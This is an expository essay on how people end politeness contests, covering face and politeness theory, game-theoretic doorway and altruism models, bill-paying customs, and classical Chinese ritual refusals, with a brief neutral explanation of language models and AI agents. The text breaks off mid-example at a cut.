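# How people end contests of politeness, and whether AI agents inherit their conventions

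## Why two polite people can get stuck

In a contest of politeness, two people each try to give way to the other. Each insists that the other go through the door first, take the last dumpling, or put their wallet away. Linguists and anthropologists have described such contests in societies as different as England, China and Iran, and in the last few years AI researchers have reported something like them in chatbots.

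Suppose Anna and Ben, two colleagues of the same age and rank, reach an office door together. Anna steps back and says "After you." Ben says "No, please, after you." They both insist, and neither goes in. This is a *deference loop*, an exchange in which each side keeps yielding to the other, so they settle nothing. Most loops last only seconds, because people who share a culture usually also share an *ending convention*, a rule or move that closes the loop. For example, if Ben were Anna's guest, he would go first and neither of them would think about it. When no such rule applies, one of them laughs, says "Well, thank you," and walks in.

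It is odd that Anna and Ben need a convention to get through an open door, since they have no quarrel and either order would suit them both. A game theorist would call this a mild coordination problem. Linguists have instead looked for the difficulty in what Ben would express about himself and Anna by going first.

### Face and the price of an offer

Anna and Ben are both looking after *face*, the public self-image that people claim for themselves and protect for each other in interaction. *Interaction Ritual* (1967), by the sociologist Erving Goffman, includes his 1955 essay on the subject, "On Face-Work", and another on what he called deference and demeanour. Deference is the appreciation that one person shows another, with a bow, a title or a held door. Demeanour is the way people carry themselves, in dress and manners as much as in speech, to seem worth appreciating. People can work on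 their own demeanour, but they depend on others for deference, and they keep receiving it by showing it in return.

Anna both honours Ben and shows that she is considerate when she lets him go through the door first. If Ben simply walks through, he accepts her deference without showing any consideration of his own. He can correct that by offering to let her go first.

Goffman called this kind of contest an "after you, Alphonse" technique, a reference to a pair of over-courteous Frenchmen in an American newspaper comic. People who are unsure what a fair division would be deliberately give themselves much less than a fair share, because they can count on the others to make up the difference. He saw this as a kind of bargaining in reverse, with each side trying to get better terms for the other. The technique gets stuck if nobody accepts the better terms, which was the comic's running joke for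 years.

The linguists Brown and Levinson (1987) later built a systematic theory on the idea of face. In *Politeness*, they wanted to explain why speakers of different languages make their speech polite in such similar ways. They divided face into two wants. Positive face is the want to have other people approve of oneself and the things one values. Negative face is the want to act without interference from others. ("Negative" doesn't mean "bad" here.) A face-threatening act is one that by its nature runs against one of these wants, in the speaker or in the hearer. A request threatens the hearer's negative face, and a criticism threatens the hearer's positive face. On this theory, speakers use much of polite language to soften such acts.

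Brown and Levinson counted offers as threats to face, even though offers benefit the hearer. Suppose Anna offers to pay for Ben's lunch. This puts some pressure on Ben, because he must now accept or refuse in front of her. If he accepts, he owes her something. According to *Social interaction and face*, an eLanguages teaching page on the theory, this is why Brown and Levinson list accepting an offer, along with expressing thanks, among the acts that may threaten the negative face of the person who performs them. If he refuses, he rebuffs her goodwill, which threatens her positive face, and he may look cold or proud, which would hurt his own.

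Brown and Levinson proposed a formula for the weight of a face-threatening act, W = D + P + R. D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is the rank of the imposition, or how intrusive the culture considers that type of act. As the total rises, speakers take more care. They may ask outright for something small, hedge and apologize when asking for more, only hint at a still larger request, and say nothing when the weight is greatest.

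At the door, every term in the sum is close to zero, because Anna and Ben know each other, they are equals, and the favour is worth about two seconds. Ben should therefore accept the offer with a nod. Brown and Levinson explain why any reply to an offer threatens someone's face, but not why two people would repeat the exchange four times over such a small favour.

### A rule with no last step

Geoffrey Leech, a linguist at Lancaster University, divided politeness into six maxims in *Principles of Pragmatics* (1983). Under the tact maxim, speakers minimize the burden on the other person, and under the generosity maxim, they minimize the benefit to themselves. The other four cover praise, modesty, agreement and sympathy. Leech noticed that the maxims work differently for the two participants. *Notes from Geoffrey Leech's Principles of Pragmatics* (García Landa, 2021) quotes the key passage,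 in which a "polite belief" that one participant has to express strongly "must be played down equally by the other participant", for whom expressing it would be impolite. For example, a guest can tell the cook that the meal was superb, but it would be impolite for the cook to agree.

Leech later combined the six maxims into one. According to *Politeness* (Leech and Larina, 2014), polite speakers express meanings that place a high value on what belongs to the other person, or a low value on what belongs to themselves, including wants, qualities, opinions, feelings and debts. The maxim covers only what people communicate, not their private motives. Anna's move is the same even if she is late for a meeting and secretly hopes that Ben refuses.

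Now let both of them follow this rule and nothing else.

1. Anna offers Ben the door. She has placed a high value on his convenience and a low value on hers, as the rule requires.
2. Ben can accept or refuse. If he accepts, he lets it stand that his convenience matters more than Anna's. Anna may politely express that belief and Ben may not. So he refuses.
3. A bare refusal would leave both of them standing there and give Anna nothing. The refusal that places the highest value on her wants is one that offers her the door: "No, after you."
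4. Anna now faces an offer, just as Ben did in step 2. The same reasoning applies to her, so she refuses and offers the door back.

Two polite people at a door can get stuck because the rule they follow depends only on the current offer, not on how many offers came before. After every two turns they are back where they began, and the reply on the hundredth turn is the same as the reply on the second. More goodwill doesn't help, because goodwill keeps the exchange going. It would end at once if either person were selfish, or in enough of a hurry to be a little rude.

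The same argument applies beyond doors. If Anna calls herself stupid, Ben has to deny it, and Anna, if she is modest, has to deny the denial. Thanks work the same way. The person who gives thanks plays up a debt, and the person who receives them plays it down ("It was nothing"), which is one more kindness to be grateful for. A dumpling eventually gets cold while two people argue over it, but nothing outside the conversation spoils while people thank each other, so a contest over thanks may be an even purer case.

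Leech devoted a section to the paradoxes of politeness in 1983, and in his last book, *The Pragmatics of Politeness* (2014), he wrote of battles for politeness. He did not think that real people stay trapped in them. In a phrase that García Landa records, speakers observe the maxims only "up to a certain point". The maxims also conflict with each other. Every "no, after you" follows the generosity maxim but goes against the agreement maxim, because it is a small disagreement. Leech and Larina use this conflict to analyse two diners who both reach for the bill. They suggest that generosity outweighs agreement in this case, so the argument counts as a polite ritual and "may continue for some time".

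Other things also limit these contests. Leech proposed a maxim in addition to tact, that a speaker should not put the hearer in a position where one of them has to be tactless. A third "I insist" does roughly that to Ben. People also notice when someone is too polite for the occasion. In Leech and Larina's example, someone says "Could I possibly interrupt?" to family members who are hogging the conversation, and it comes across as cold sarcasm. Speakers also need to seem truthful, and an overdone offer begins to sound insincere.

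All of this makes it likely that a loop will stop, but doesn't determine where. Leech attached no numbers to his maxims, and "up to a certain point" accurately reflects that gap. If the pull to agree grows at the same rate for both diners, they may give in at the same moment and collide again. Two people therefore need an ending convention, known to both, that distinguishes between them or sets when to stop.

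### Where insisting is no imposition

The explanation so far assumes that even a kind offer imposes on the person who receives it. Many scholars think this idea is Western and that Brown and Levinson mistook it for a universal one. Lim surveyed the criticism in *Politeness in the 1990s* and found that the largest body of objections concerned the claim that positive and negative face are universal. Critics also complained that the theory focuses too much on the hearer's face. That criticism is fair in the doorway example, where Ben is worried largely about how he himself will look.

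Gu Yueguo argued in 1990 that, in ordinary circumstances, a Chinese speaker who makes an offer or an invitation does not threaten the hearer's freedom, and that a host who keeps inviting after the guest has said no is showing sincerity. Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide used Japanese to raise a more fundamental objection to Brown and Levinson. Matsumoto held that Japanese speakers are less concerned with guarding a private territory than with their position relative to others. Even a remark as harmless as "Today is Saturday" needs a verb form that fits the speaker's relation to the listener. Ide called this side of politeness discernment (*wakimae*). In her account, speakers recognise what their place and the occasion call for and comply more or less automatically, whereas Brown and Levinson had described individuals choosing a strategy to get what they want.

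Russian invitations raise a similar problem. An English speaker may invite a friend to dinner and add that it is short notice and the friend should not worry about having other plans. According to Leech and Larina, this would sound rather impolite and even offensive to a Russian, because a host who offers so many ways out seems not to want the guest. A Russian host may instead say that the birthday party is compulsory, and Western guests sometimes feel forced by such invitations. The evidence consists of examples, many from Larina's own collection, without counts of how often people talk this way, and the article warns against treating any culture as uniform. But the examples fit what Gu reported for Chinese, and Leech and Larina are otherwise rather sympathetic to Brown and Levinson.

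They reply on Brown and Levinson's behalf that the 1978 text already stated that "the application of the principles differs systematically across cultures", and among groups within a culture. The formula allows for this because R, the rank of the imposition, varies with the culture or group. Brown and Levinson contrasted the United States, where an offer is a light matter, with Japan, where even a glass of ice water could put the person who accepted it under a heavy obligation. The formula can accommodate Gu if R for invitations in China is set near zero.

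The reply works well against Gu's objection but poorly against Ide's. Telling someone that it is Saturday threatens nobody's face, so there is no imposition to rank, yet a Japanese speaker still has to pick a verb form. The flexibility also weakens the theory, because if a theorist can explain each surprising custom by resetting R after the fact, the theory rules out very little until somebody measures R independently.

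The dispute matters for the doorway, though the critics did not emphasise this. If Gu is right, each renewed offer in England imposes a little more on the hearer, which gives a considerate person a reason to stop. Where insisting is not an imposition, that reason disappears, and Anna can keep insisting and Ben can keep resisting, with each repetition reflecting well on them. Leech's asymmetry still holds, since it never relied on negative face. One would therefore expect longer loops in such places, and Leech and Larina do report that people in China go through more rounds of offering food than people in Britain. Ide's discernment has the opposite effect. If both people can see which of them ranks higher, and custom lets that person go first, they have nothing to negotiate and the loop never starts. A strong sense of social position can thus prevent the contest that a strong sense of warmth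 prolongs, and many societies have a strong sense of both.

The dispute between "Eastern" and "Western" theories of politeness is partly exaggerated. Leech and Larina place every culture somewhere on a scale between group values and individual values, and they reject both pure universalism and pure relativism. They point out that if cultures had nothing in common here, it would make no sense to use the word "politeness" for all of them.

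### Contests as rituals

People who have done this all their lives do not work out each reply from a maxim. They know how the exchange goes. Goffman used "ritual" broadly, for the many small acts by which people treat one another's selves as something close to sacred. The linguist Dániel Kádár, who has written several books on ritual in language, gives *interaction ritual* a tighter sense. It is a recurrent, conventional form of interaction that the participants recognise as such, which gives each of them rights and obligations, and through which they confirm or change their relationship. The literal content of the words matters less than performing the part properly. A host who presses a guest to stay is discharging an obligation of the host's role, whether or not there is any more food in the house. (Whether the host means it is a separate puzzle, about offers that both sides understand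 as not literal.)

On this view, the four-step argument about Anna and Ben left out the ordered ritual that real participants follow. People who know the order know how far along they are, so the same words can mean different things at different points, and a third "no" may be sincere even if the first was a courtesy. The rule taken from Leech took no account of earlier turns, whereas a ritual does and also has a last step. But a ritual can fail in a new way, because its order helps only people who have learned it. A foreigner at the table may follow every general principle of politeness and still stop one round too early.

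### Language models and AI agents

Some of the newer contests are between *language models*, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. To make one, developers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, often billions. They run it over books, websites, film scripts, forum threads and other text, and at each point the network outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. Training then adjusts the numbers to make the actual next word more probable. To write, the program picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats. At this stage the model only continues text, so if it is given the first half of a scene in which two polite people meet at a door, it will produce a plausible second half.

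*Post-training* follows this first pass over text and turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically train the model further on sample conversations that contain good replies. They also have people or other models score its replies, and adjust it towards the ones that score well. Most people know the result as a chatbot. The user sends a message, the surrounding software passes it to the model, and the model replies.

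An *AI agent* is a language model set up to act over many steps, with tools or with other agents. The model might write a request to search the web or edit a file. The surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model outputs a signal that it has finished or the software reaches its step limit. Developers can also connect two agents so that each one's output becomes the other's input. In the simplest arrangement, every message, even one that contains only thanks, makes the receiving model run again.

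## Who goes first and who pays the bill

English speakers sometimes call a contest of politeness an Alphonse and Gaston routine, after the two Frenchmen in the comic strip that Goffman's phrase refers to. Frederick Burr Opper began the strip in 1901, and the pair often kept bowing to each other while some disaster approached. Baseball commentators still use the names when two fielders each leave a fly ball to the other and it drops between them.

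### The doorway as a game

The joke works because the two men are so alike. A small game with invented numbers shows why their similarity matters. Anna and Ben reach the door, and each chooses at the same moment whether to yield or go. If one yields and the other goes, both get inside. The one who yields gets 3 and the other gets 2, because yielding also feels gracious. If both yield, nobody gets in and each gets 0. If both go, they bump shoulders and each gets −1. In the table, Anna's number comes first.

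| | Ben yields | Ben goes |
|---|---|---|
| Anna yields | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Anna goes | 2, 3 | −1, −1 |

If Ben goes, Anna does better to yield (3) than to go (−1). If he yields, she does better to go (2) than to yield (0). The same holds for Ben, so either order is an equilibrium, meaning that neither person gains by switching alone. But the payoffs don't determine which of the two orders will occur, and each person slightly prefers to be the one who yields.

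There is one more equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Let q be the probability that Ben yields.

- If Anna yields, she gets 0 × q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 3q on average.
- If Anna goes, she gets 2 × q − 1 × (1 − q) = 3q − 1 on average.

Anna will leave the choice to chance only if these are equal, which happens when q = 2/3. The game is the same from Ben's side, so she also yields with probability 2/3. The chance that exactly one of them goes is 2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/9. The chance that both yield is also 4/9, and they collide the remaining 1/9 of the time. If they start over after each failure, they need 1 ÷ (4/9) = 2.25 rounds on average, and about one pair in nineteen is still outside after five rounds. Each of them gets an average of 1 per round, half of what even the goer would get if they had a rule for who goes first.

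Contests last longer when people take later rounds into account. If a payoff that comes one round later is worth a fraction d of what it is worth now, the same calculation gives q = (4 − 3d)/(6 − 5d). At d = 0.9, each person yields about 87% of the time and the average contest lasts 4.3 rounds. As d approaches 1, delay barely reduces the payoff, q also approaches 1, and the average length grows without limit. Being in a hurry lowers d, which shortens the contest.

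Without chance, Anna and Ben may never get in at all. Suppose they follow the same fixed rule, which determines each move from what has happened so far, and nothing distinguishes one from the other. They make the same move in the first round because neither has any history. Both have then seen the same thing, so they make the same move in the second round and in every round after that. They never reach a round in which only one of them goes. Leech's rule, under which a polite person answers every offer with another, is a simple example, but a more complicated rule does no better. If both plan to yield three times and then go, they yield three times and collide. People are rarely so alike, and a cough or a half-step usually breaks the tie. Two copies of the same computer program, such as a language model, can be much more alike than two people.

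### Whether kindness causes the contest

Anna and Ben both prefer to yield in this game, perhaps because they care about each other. The economist Theodore Bergstrom worked out what such caring would imply in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989), which includes a puzzle about Romeo and Juliet, who are in love and both like spaghetti. Each has a "hedonimeter", or pleasure gauge, on the belly, which the other can read through their thin clothes.

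R is Romeo's happiness and J is Juliet's. Romeo gets pleasure r from his own spaghetti, and Juliet gets pleasure s from hers. Romeo weights Juliet's happiness by a, and she weights his by b.

R = r + aJ and J = s + bR

Each equation contains the other person's happiness. Substituting one into the other removes it.

R = (r + as)/(1 − ab) and J = (s + br)/(1 − ab)

Now suppose they divide one plate of spaghetti, with Romeo trying to maximize *r* + *as* and Juliet trying to maximize *s* + *br*. Romeo would hand over spaghetti until another forkful would give him *a* times as much pleasure as it would give Juliet. Juliet would have him stop when another forkful would give him 1/*b* times as much pleasure as it would give her. People get less out of each extra forkful as their portion grows, so a higher ratio means less spaghetti for Romeo. He therefore wants a smaller portion than Juliet wants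 him to have exactly when *a* > 1/*b*, or *ab* > 1.

For example, suppose pleasure rises with the logarithm of the portion. If both weights are 1/2, Romeo wants two thirds of the plate and Juliet wants him to have one third, so each wants the larger share. If both weights are 2, Romeo wants only one third and Juliet wants him to have two thirds, so each wants the other to have more. Bergstrom found that when ab is above 1, all the lovers' disagreements are of this second kind.

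The model of happiness also breaks down here. If ab is above 1, then 1 − ab is negative, and the formulas imply that more spaghetti makes both lovers less happy. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) discusses an example in which both weights are 2. If Romeo loses one unit of pleasure, Juliet loses two units of happiness, Romeo then loses four more, and the losses keep growing. A forum post, *Taking into account another's preferences*, describes the everyday version, in which two people each want to do whatever the other wants, and gives ab < 1 as the condition for avoiding it.

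Ray and Vohra also prove a more general result about games in which people affect each other only through their happiness, and in which this feedback settles on a single stable answer. Every equilibrium of such a game is Pareto optimal, meaning no other outcome would make one person better off without making someone else worse off. So two people whose love is stable in this sense cannot get stuck in a standoff that both would be glad to end.

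The spiral disappears if Romeo cares about Juliet's dinner rather than her overall happiness. He would then press food on her even if she would be happier watching him eat it, as some hosts do. But if the two weights are equal, both must still be above 1, so each has to care more about the other's dinner than about their own. Some parents feel that way about their children, but two colleagues at an office door probably don't feel that way about each other.

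A small concern for appearances can produce the same contest without any love. If Anna and Ben each get 2 for getting inside, whoever goes first, and the one who yields gets 1 more for looking considerate, the payoffs are exactly those of the doorway game. If the credit for yielding is c instead of 1, each yields with probability (3 + c)/(5 + c). A credit of 5 raises this probability to 4/5 and the average contest to 3.1 rounds. With no credit, the probability is still 3/5 and the average contest lasts 2.1 rounds. Most of the delay in the original game therefore comes from the missing tie-breaker rather than from manners. Strangers in a corridor who keep stepping to the same side also lack a tie-breaker.

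But onlookers may give people credit for insisting even when it settles nothing. If Anna and Ben value this credit more than getting inside, they both do best to keep yielding.

Some offers to pay a restaurant bill seem to be made only out of courtesy. The Duke Chronicle's *Check please* (2011), a student's column about meals in Seoul and Beijing, describes people who fight for the bill although everyone at the table knows who will end up paying. China Simplified's *Chinese dinner etiquette to pay or not to pay* (2014), a popular guide, advises diners who really want to pay to grab the bill fast and look angry if anybody offers money, and says those who are only being courteous can reach for a wallet in the wrong pocket. These sources are recollections and advice, and neither counts how often people mean their offers, but the advice would make little sense if every offer were sincere.

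*Politeness Battles and Paying Bills in the Palestinian Society* (Eshreteh, 2020) draws on natural conversations from four situations. Eshreteh concluded that people who pay care more about making the other person feel wanted than about being honest or direct. He interprets battles over the bill as expressions of intimacy and generosity. If he is right, the display is itself a kindness, and letting a friend pay without a struggle might hurt their feelings even though it would save time. Iranians also compete to pay, as part of the system of courtesy called taarof.

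### Rank, age and invitation

An ending convention gives Anna and Ben different roles. If both know that the senior person goes first, and Ben is senior, then Anna yields and Ben walks in, without either having to guess what the other will do.

Seniority often decides who pays for a meal. According to DigMandarin's *Unwritten Rules for Paying Dinner Bill In China*, a page on a language-teaching site, older people generally pay for younger ones, men for women, and the person who did the inviting for the guest. *101 Stories for Foreigners to Understand Chinese People* (2012) describes two couples in a Chinese restaurant who argue loudly and snatch the bill from each other. In the book's account, the senior man pays, so someone who insists too hard is challenging his position. The convention thus limits how long a junior person can politely keep insisting.

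Rank cannot decide between two friends of the same age and standing. The rules can also conflict. A woman who invites her uncle to dinner should pay because she is the host, but he should pay because he is older and a man. Each then has a good rule to justify insisting, and the contest may last longer than if they had no rule.

An invitation can settle in advance who pays. In *Payment offers, suggestions to share expenses and payment negotiation sequences* (2025), the linguist Anne Barron compares first dates on British and German television. She points out that the German verb *einladen* can mean either to invite someone or to treat them, so a German who uses it in the second sense has already offered to pay. The British daters never use the word "invite" when they discuss payment. They say things like "This one's on me", and Barron found that even a bare "No" could work as an offer to pay.

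That "No" does the same job as Ben's "No, after you" at the door. *I'll get it* (Barron, 2025), which studies only the British programme, describes what other researchers call an embedded offer, where someone refuses an offer by making another. In Barron's general pattern, a refused offer has an opening move, some number of countermoves, and a final move that produces an outcome. The exchange "Drink?", "No, thanks", "No problem" has one countermove. Each renewed offer or refusal adds another, and a deference loop occurs when the countermoves continue and neither person makes the final move. Barron notes that the programme's editors choose which exchanges to show and that the daters know they are on television, so the data cannot establish how often British couples argue over a bill.

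First dates also show what happens when people no longer agree on a convention. American surveys that Barron reviews have long found that both sexes expect the man to pay on a first date. In a 2015 online survey by Lever and colleagues, however, 57% of the women said they always offered to pay some share, even on a first date. Among women who said they would offer, 32% preferred the man to refuse, and a further 34% said they would resent it if he expected them to contribute. But 64% of the men thought that women should contribute. So a man who accepts the money because he thinks that is fair may disappoint a woman who offered it as a courtesy. These are reported attitudes, and people may act differently when the bill comes. Some couples avoid the problem by suggesting that they split the bill, an option people don't have when deciding who goes through a door first.

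### Position and order of arrival

Where people are standing can decide the order without anyone comparing ages. Whoever reaches a door first can hold it while the other person walks through. The psychologists Joseph Santamaria and David Rosenbaum of Pennsylvania State University studied this habit by recording 148 people as they approached and passed through a busy door, according to The Guardian's *A question of etiquette*.

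*Etiquette and Effort* (Santamaria and Rosenbaum, 2011) proposes that people hold a door for someone when they expect this to take less total effort than each person opening it alone, and that they expect the follower to share this belief. Rosenbaum says in the Association for Psychological Science's *More Reasons to Be Nice* that following social codes is "undoubtedly part of it", but that people also form an idea of how much physical effort others will make.

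Suppose opening a door takes 4 units of effort, and holding it open takes 1 more for each second. If Ben is two seconds behind Anna, they use 6 units together if she holds the door and 8 if she lets it close. If he is ten seconds behind, they use 14 units if she holds it and still 8 if she doesn't, so she should let it close.

This theory gives Ben a reason to accept. While he protests, Anna keeps holding the door, and her courtesy saves less effort with each second. A kind person who understands this walks through and says thank you. The explanation fits best when one person has clearly reached the door first. It fits less well if Anna and Ben arrive together and the door is already open, because neither order then saves much effort.

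Traffic engineers have made order of arrival a formal rule. At an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign, American drivers go in the order they arrive. If two cars arrive at the same time on crossing roads, the driver on the left yields to the driver on the right. Nobody has to know who is older, kinder or more important, and as long as both drivers follow the rule, the result is the same even if both feel generous.

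Drivers can still disagree about who stopped first, and the tie-breaker fails when four cars arrive together from four directions, because each driver must yield to the car on the right and nobody may go. A courteous driver can also undo the rule by waving someone through out of turn. The other driver must then choose between following the rule and accepting the wave, and may wave back. They are then in the doorway game again, except that they could crash if both go.

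### Taking turns

People who expect to meet again can settle a contest by taking turns. China Simplified suggests "I'll get the next one" as a way to give in. The speaker lets the friend pay today and claims the honour for next time, so neither has to look stingy. In the doorway game, a pair who alternated would average 2.5 per door, compared with 1 for a pair who chose at random. In buildings with two sets of doors, turn-taking happens automatically, because whoever goes through the first door usually reaches the second one first and can hold it.

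*101 Stories for Foreigners to Understand Chinese People* presents taking turns as the normal practice among friends, and the Duke Chronicle's columnist similarly writes that when someone pays, everyone understands that the favor will be returned. On this view, fighting over the bill is less generous than it seems, because the winner can expect the other friend to pay for a later dinner. This gentle obligation also gives the two friends a reason to meet again.

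Taking turns doesn't work for two people who will never see each other again. It also doesn't settle who pays first, since each can say either "you get the next one" or "I'll get the next one". Later on, friends may remember the order differently, and generous friends are likely to make mistakes that prolong the contest, each recalling that the other paid last time. The meals may also differ in price. China Simplified offers a bargaining line based on this difference, in which one person asks to pay this cheap bill and proposes that the friend buy a fancier dinner later.

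### Paying before anyone can object

A determined host can avoid the argument by getting up during the meal, as if to go to the restroom, and paying the bill on the way. China Simplified and DigMandarin both describe this trick. It works because the two people no longer choose at the same time. Once Anna has paid, Ben can only thank her or complain. Similarly, once one person has walked through a door, the other can no longer go first.

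Paying is less final than walking through a door. The Duke Chronicle's column describes losers who try, sometimes sneakily, to stuff cash into the winner's pockets on the way out of the restaurant. Two people can also try to pay secretly on the same evening, because everyone knows the trick. If Anna leaves her card with a waiter before the meal and Ben quietly pays at the till, the restaurant may charge them both, and they have to argue about which payment to cancel. If the cashier notices in time, Ben learns that he has lost and can restart the contest at the counter. Someone who expects this may pay even earlier, or become suspicious whenever a friend leaves the table.

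A secret payment also deprives the other person of the chance to be seen offering. This can insult someone who wanted the honour, though it is a relief to someone who mostly wanted to avoid the expense. Vice's *A man knocked out his friend because he was insulted* reports an extreme case from Guangzhou, where a group of friends competed over the bill for a late meal after a night at a bar. A 25-year-old named Zhong won and paid for everyone. Although he paid openly, one of the friends felt such a loss of face that he knocked Zhong out. This is a single news story about men who had been drinking, but it shows that the rivalry can continue after the bill is paid. An offer to let the loser pay next time is meant to prevent that kind of resentment, and it costs the winner nothing that evening.

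## Offers and refusals in China

In classical Chinese etiquette, people were expected to refuse an offer a set number of times, whereas most conventions for doors and restaurant bills save someone from having to refuse.

### Three grades of declining

Zheng Xuan (127–200), a Han dynasty scholar, explained the numbers in his commentary on the *Yili*, a Confucian handbook of ceremonies. He distinguished three grades of refusal.

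| Grade | Refusals | What the person offering should do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritual (*lici*) | One | Offer a second time | Acceptance |
| Firm (*guci*) | Two | Offer a second and a third time | Acceptance |
| Final (*zhongci*) | Three | Stop | Refusal |

Linguists today use *ritual refusal* more broadly, for any refusal that custom requires and that both sides expect to be followed by another offer. Both refusals in a firm declining are ritual refusals in this sense.

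The *Yili* contains examples of all three grades. Steele (1917), in *Visits of One Officer to Another*, translated its chapter on how officers should call on each other. An officer who visits an equal for the first time brings a pheasant, freshly killed in winter or dried in summer, and asks for an interview. The host replies that the visitor is demeaning himself by coming, and tells him to go home so that the host can hurry over to see him instead. The visitor asks again, and the host persists in sending him home. When the visitor persists too, the host gives way. The host then declines the pheasant twice before he agrees to accept it.

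The officers' argument about who should visit whom is the same as Anna and Ben's at the office door, since each man offers to take the trouble himself. Anna and Ben would still collide if they both planned to yield three times and then go. The officers avoid this because only the host has a set number of refusals. The visitor keeps asking until the host agrees, so they never give way at the same moment.

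The grade depends on who is calling. When an ordinary officer visits a great officer, the great officer "declines altogether" to receive the present. If the visitor used to belong to his household, he declines only once and then accepts. As the man leaves, an usher follows him outside the gate to return the gift, which he declines twice and then takes back. Both visitors go home with their presents, but the former member of the household has at least had the chance to give his. Equals return gifts as well, though more slowly. The host brings the pheasant back when he repays the visit, and its first owner protests and then accepts it. (In winter this was presumably a reason to repay visits promptly.)

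Rank could also rule out refusing at all. When a prince's usher hands back the gift of a visitor from another state, the visitor takes it back at once. The *Book of Rites*, another Confucian classic, has a similar rule for gifts from elders. In the translation by the Scottish missionary James Legge, *Text of Confucianism Part 01* (1879), neither a youth nor a person of low standing "presumes to decline" such a gift.

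The *Book of Rites* also has a script for starting a party game called pitch-pot, in which people throw arrows into a pot. In Legge's translation of the chapter *Tou Hu*, the host apologises for his crooked arrows and his pot "with its wry mouth", and begs the guest to amuse himself with them. The guest has already enjoyed excellent food and drink, so he asks to decline this further pleasure. The host says that such poor equipment isn't worth declining. The guest declines "firmly", and the host asks a third time. The guest replies that he has firmly declined but the host will not allow it, so he will respectfully obey.

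This exchange ends for two reasons. One is that the speakers' wording shows which round they have reached. In the Chinese text, the guest's second refusal contains the word *gu*, "firm", which also appears in Zheng Xuan's name for that grade of refusal. A host who hears it knows that one more request will probably be enough. Anna and Ben had no such signal under the simple rule taken from Leech.

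The other reason is that the pitch-pot guest accepts out of obedience. He makes clear that he wanted to decline and is yielding to the host's wish, so he can accept and still be the more deferential of the two. Ben could not accept the door from Anna without seeming to agree that his convenience mattered more than hers.

Both classics prescribe behaviour, so neither is evidence of how often real officials refused the required number of times. A busy official may well have accepted the pheasant sooner.

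### Refusing an empire

People followed the same convention when far more was at stake. In 220, twenty years after Zheng Xuan's death, the last Han emperor offered to abdicate in favour of Cao Pi, the King of Wei. Cao Pi's family had controlled the government for more than two decades, and the emperor could not deny him anything. Cao Pi nevertheless declined the throne and sent back the imperial seal. His officials begged him to reconsider, citing omens, and he turned them down too. He rejected three edicts of abdication before accepting a fourth, and that December he became the first emperor of the Wei dynasty.

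The refusals helped Cao Pi because they let him claim that he was obeying the emperor and Heaven by giving in to repeated requests, not usurping the throne. His acceptance had the same form as the pitch-pot guest's, but by Zheng Xuan's count a third refusal was final, so the emperor should have stopped asking. It seems that people had to show more reluctance before accepting a larger prize.

A guest who refuses dinner out of politeness runs a small risk that the host will believe the refusal and withdraw the offer. Cao Pi could refuse extra times with almost no such risk, because he controlled the person making the offer.

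### Gifts without a fixed count

Modern gift-giving follows a looser version of the classical script. Zhu, Li and Qian described it in *The sequential organisation of gift offering and acceptance in Chinese* (2000). The giver offers the gift, the recipient declines, and the giver offers again. This may repeat before the recipient accepts.

Because these further rounds are optional, the two people have to work out together when to stop. CARLA's *Chinese Refusals*, a teaching page from a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, advises learners that Chinese speakers normally refuse an invitation or an offer several times before accepting it, and calls these refusals "almost obligatory". "Several" is less helpful to a foreigner than a fixed number, such as two, would be. The page's sample exchanges, from a 1995 study by Chen, Ye and Zhang, go through three rounds.

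The content of the offers helps to make up for the missing number. According to CARLA, a guest who declines a dinner invitation gives reasons that concern the host's costs, such as the trouble of cooking. A sincere host denies the trouble and describes the meal as a casual get-together. When the guest finally accepts, it is in words that again keep the cost small. The host thus makes the favour sound smaller with each round, until the guest can accept it without seeming to ask for much. The pitch-pot host did the same when he ran down his arrows. A host who doesn't expect the guest to stay can close the exchange with "then next time", which postpones the offer and leaves nobody rejected. (How listeners tell which offers and refusals are meant is a separate problem.)

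Li (2020), in *A Polite and Respectful Acceptance*, compared conversations from the 1960s, the 1980s and the 2000s with excerpts from the *Book of Rites*. Li argues that when Chinese speakers refuse a gift, the refusal shows humility and respect for the giver and implicitly accepts the gift. This explanation fits the early rounds of an exchange well, but it can't be true of every refusal, or nobody could turn down a gift. The evidence is also thin, with only one conversation from each period. The conversations resemble the classical script, but people could have developed the same convention independently, as Libyan hosts and guests seem to have done.

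Two projects treat the gift sequence as a custom still in use. In *Offering gifts in Chinese*, Kádár, House and colleagues (2025) approach it as an interaction ritual in Kádár's sense. Bao and Su's *Grant Project Report* (2025) describes online materials that teach learners of Chinese how to offer and accept gifts.

### The small bite

At a dinner, the host can start a new contest with every dish. The linguist Rong Chen described this custom in *Food-plying and Chinese politeness* (1996).

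The contest begins when the host offers more food and the guest declines. The host may then say that the guest has eaten very little. This makes it harder for the guest to use the most natural excuse, being full, because it now means contradicting the host.

If the guest still declines, the host may belittle the food. Hosts can call their own cooking poor, but it would be rude for a guest to agree. A guest who keeps refusing at this point may seem to agree, and eating something is the most convincing way to disagree.

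Finally, the host may threaten to be offended. Until then, refusing is the modest choice, because it takes nothing from the host and keeps the guest from looking greedy. Once the host says that a refusal would hurt, the considerate choice is to eat. This changes what politeness requires, so the guest takes a small bite, giving in without becoming any less polite.

When the guest takes a single bite, both guest and host get most of what they want. The host has shown generosity by pressing food on a guest who accepted it. The guest has refused often enough to seem modest, has shown respect for the cooking, and has had to eat only a mouthful.

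Such a token acceptance is possible because people can take a very small amount of food. They can't partly accept an offer to go through a door first, and Cao Pi could not have partly accepted the throne. The officers in the *Yili* could not politely divide their pheasant either, but they reached a similar compromise by each owning it for part of the time, so the giver got to give and the recipient didn't profit.

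A token acceptance can also fail to end the contest. The host may take the bite as a sign of appetite and offer more, and a guest who was sincerely refusing has then made their refusal less convincing.

### When insisting ends in a refusal

A lunch in eastern Libya shows how a host and guest can get past this difficulty. Grainger, Kerkam and colleagues (*Offering and hospitality in Arabic and English*, 2015) recorded a hostess, Najwa, offering cake to her friend Amal.

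1. Najwa offers a piece. Amal says she doesn't want any and wishes her good health, a set phrase of thanks.
2. Najwa asks her, for God's sake, to have just one. Amal says that she is on a diet.
3. Najwa suggests taking a day off from the diet. Amal refuses the cake again but takes a spoonful of nuts.
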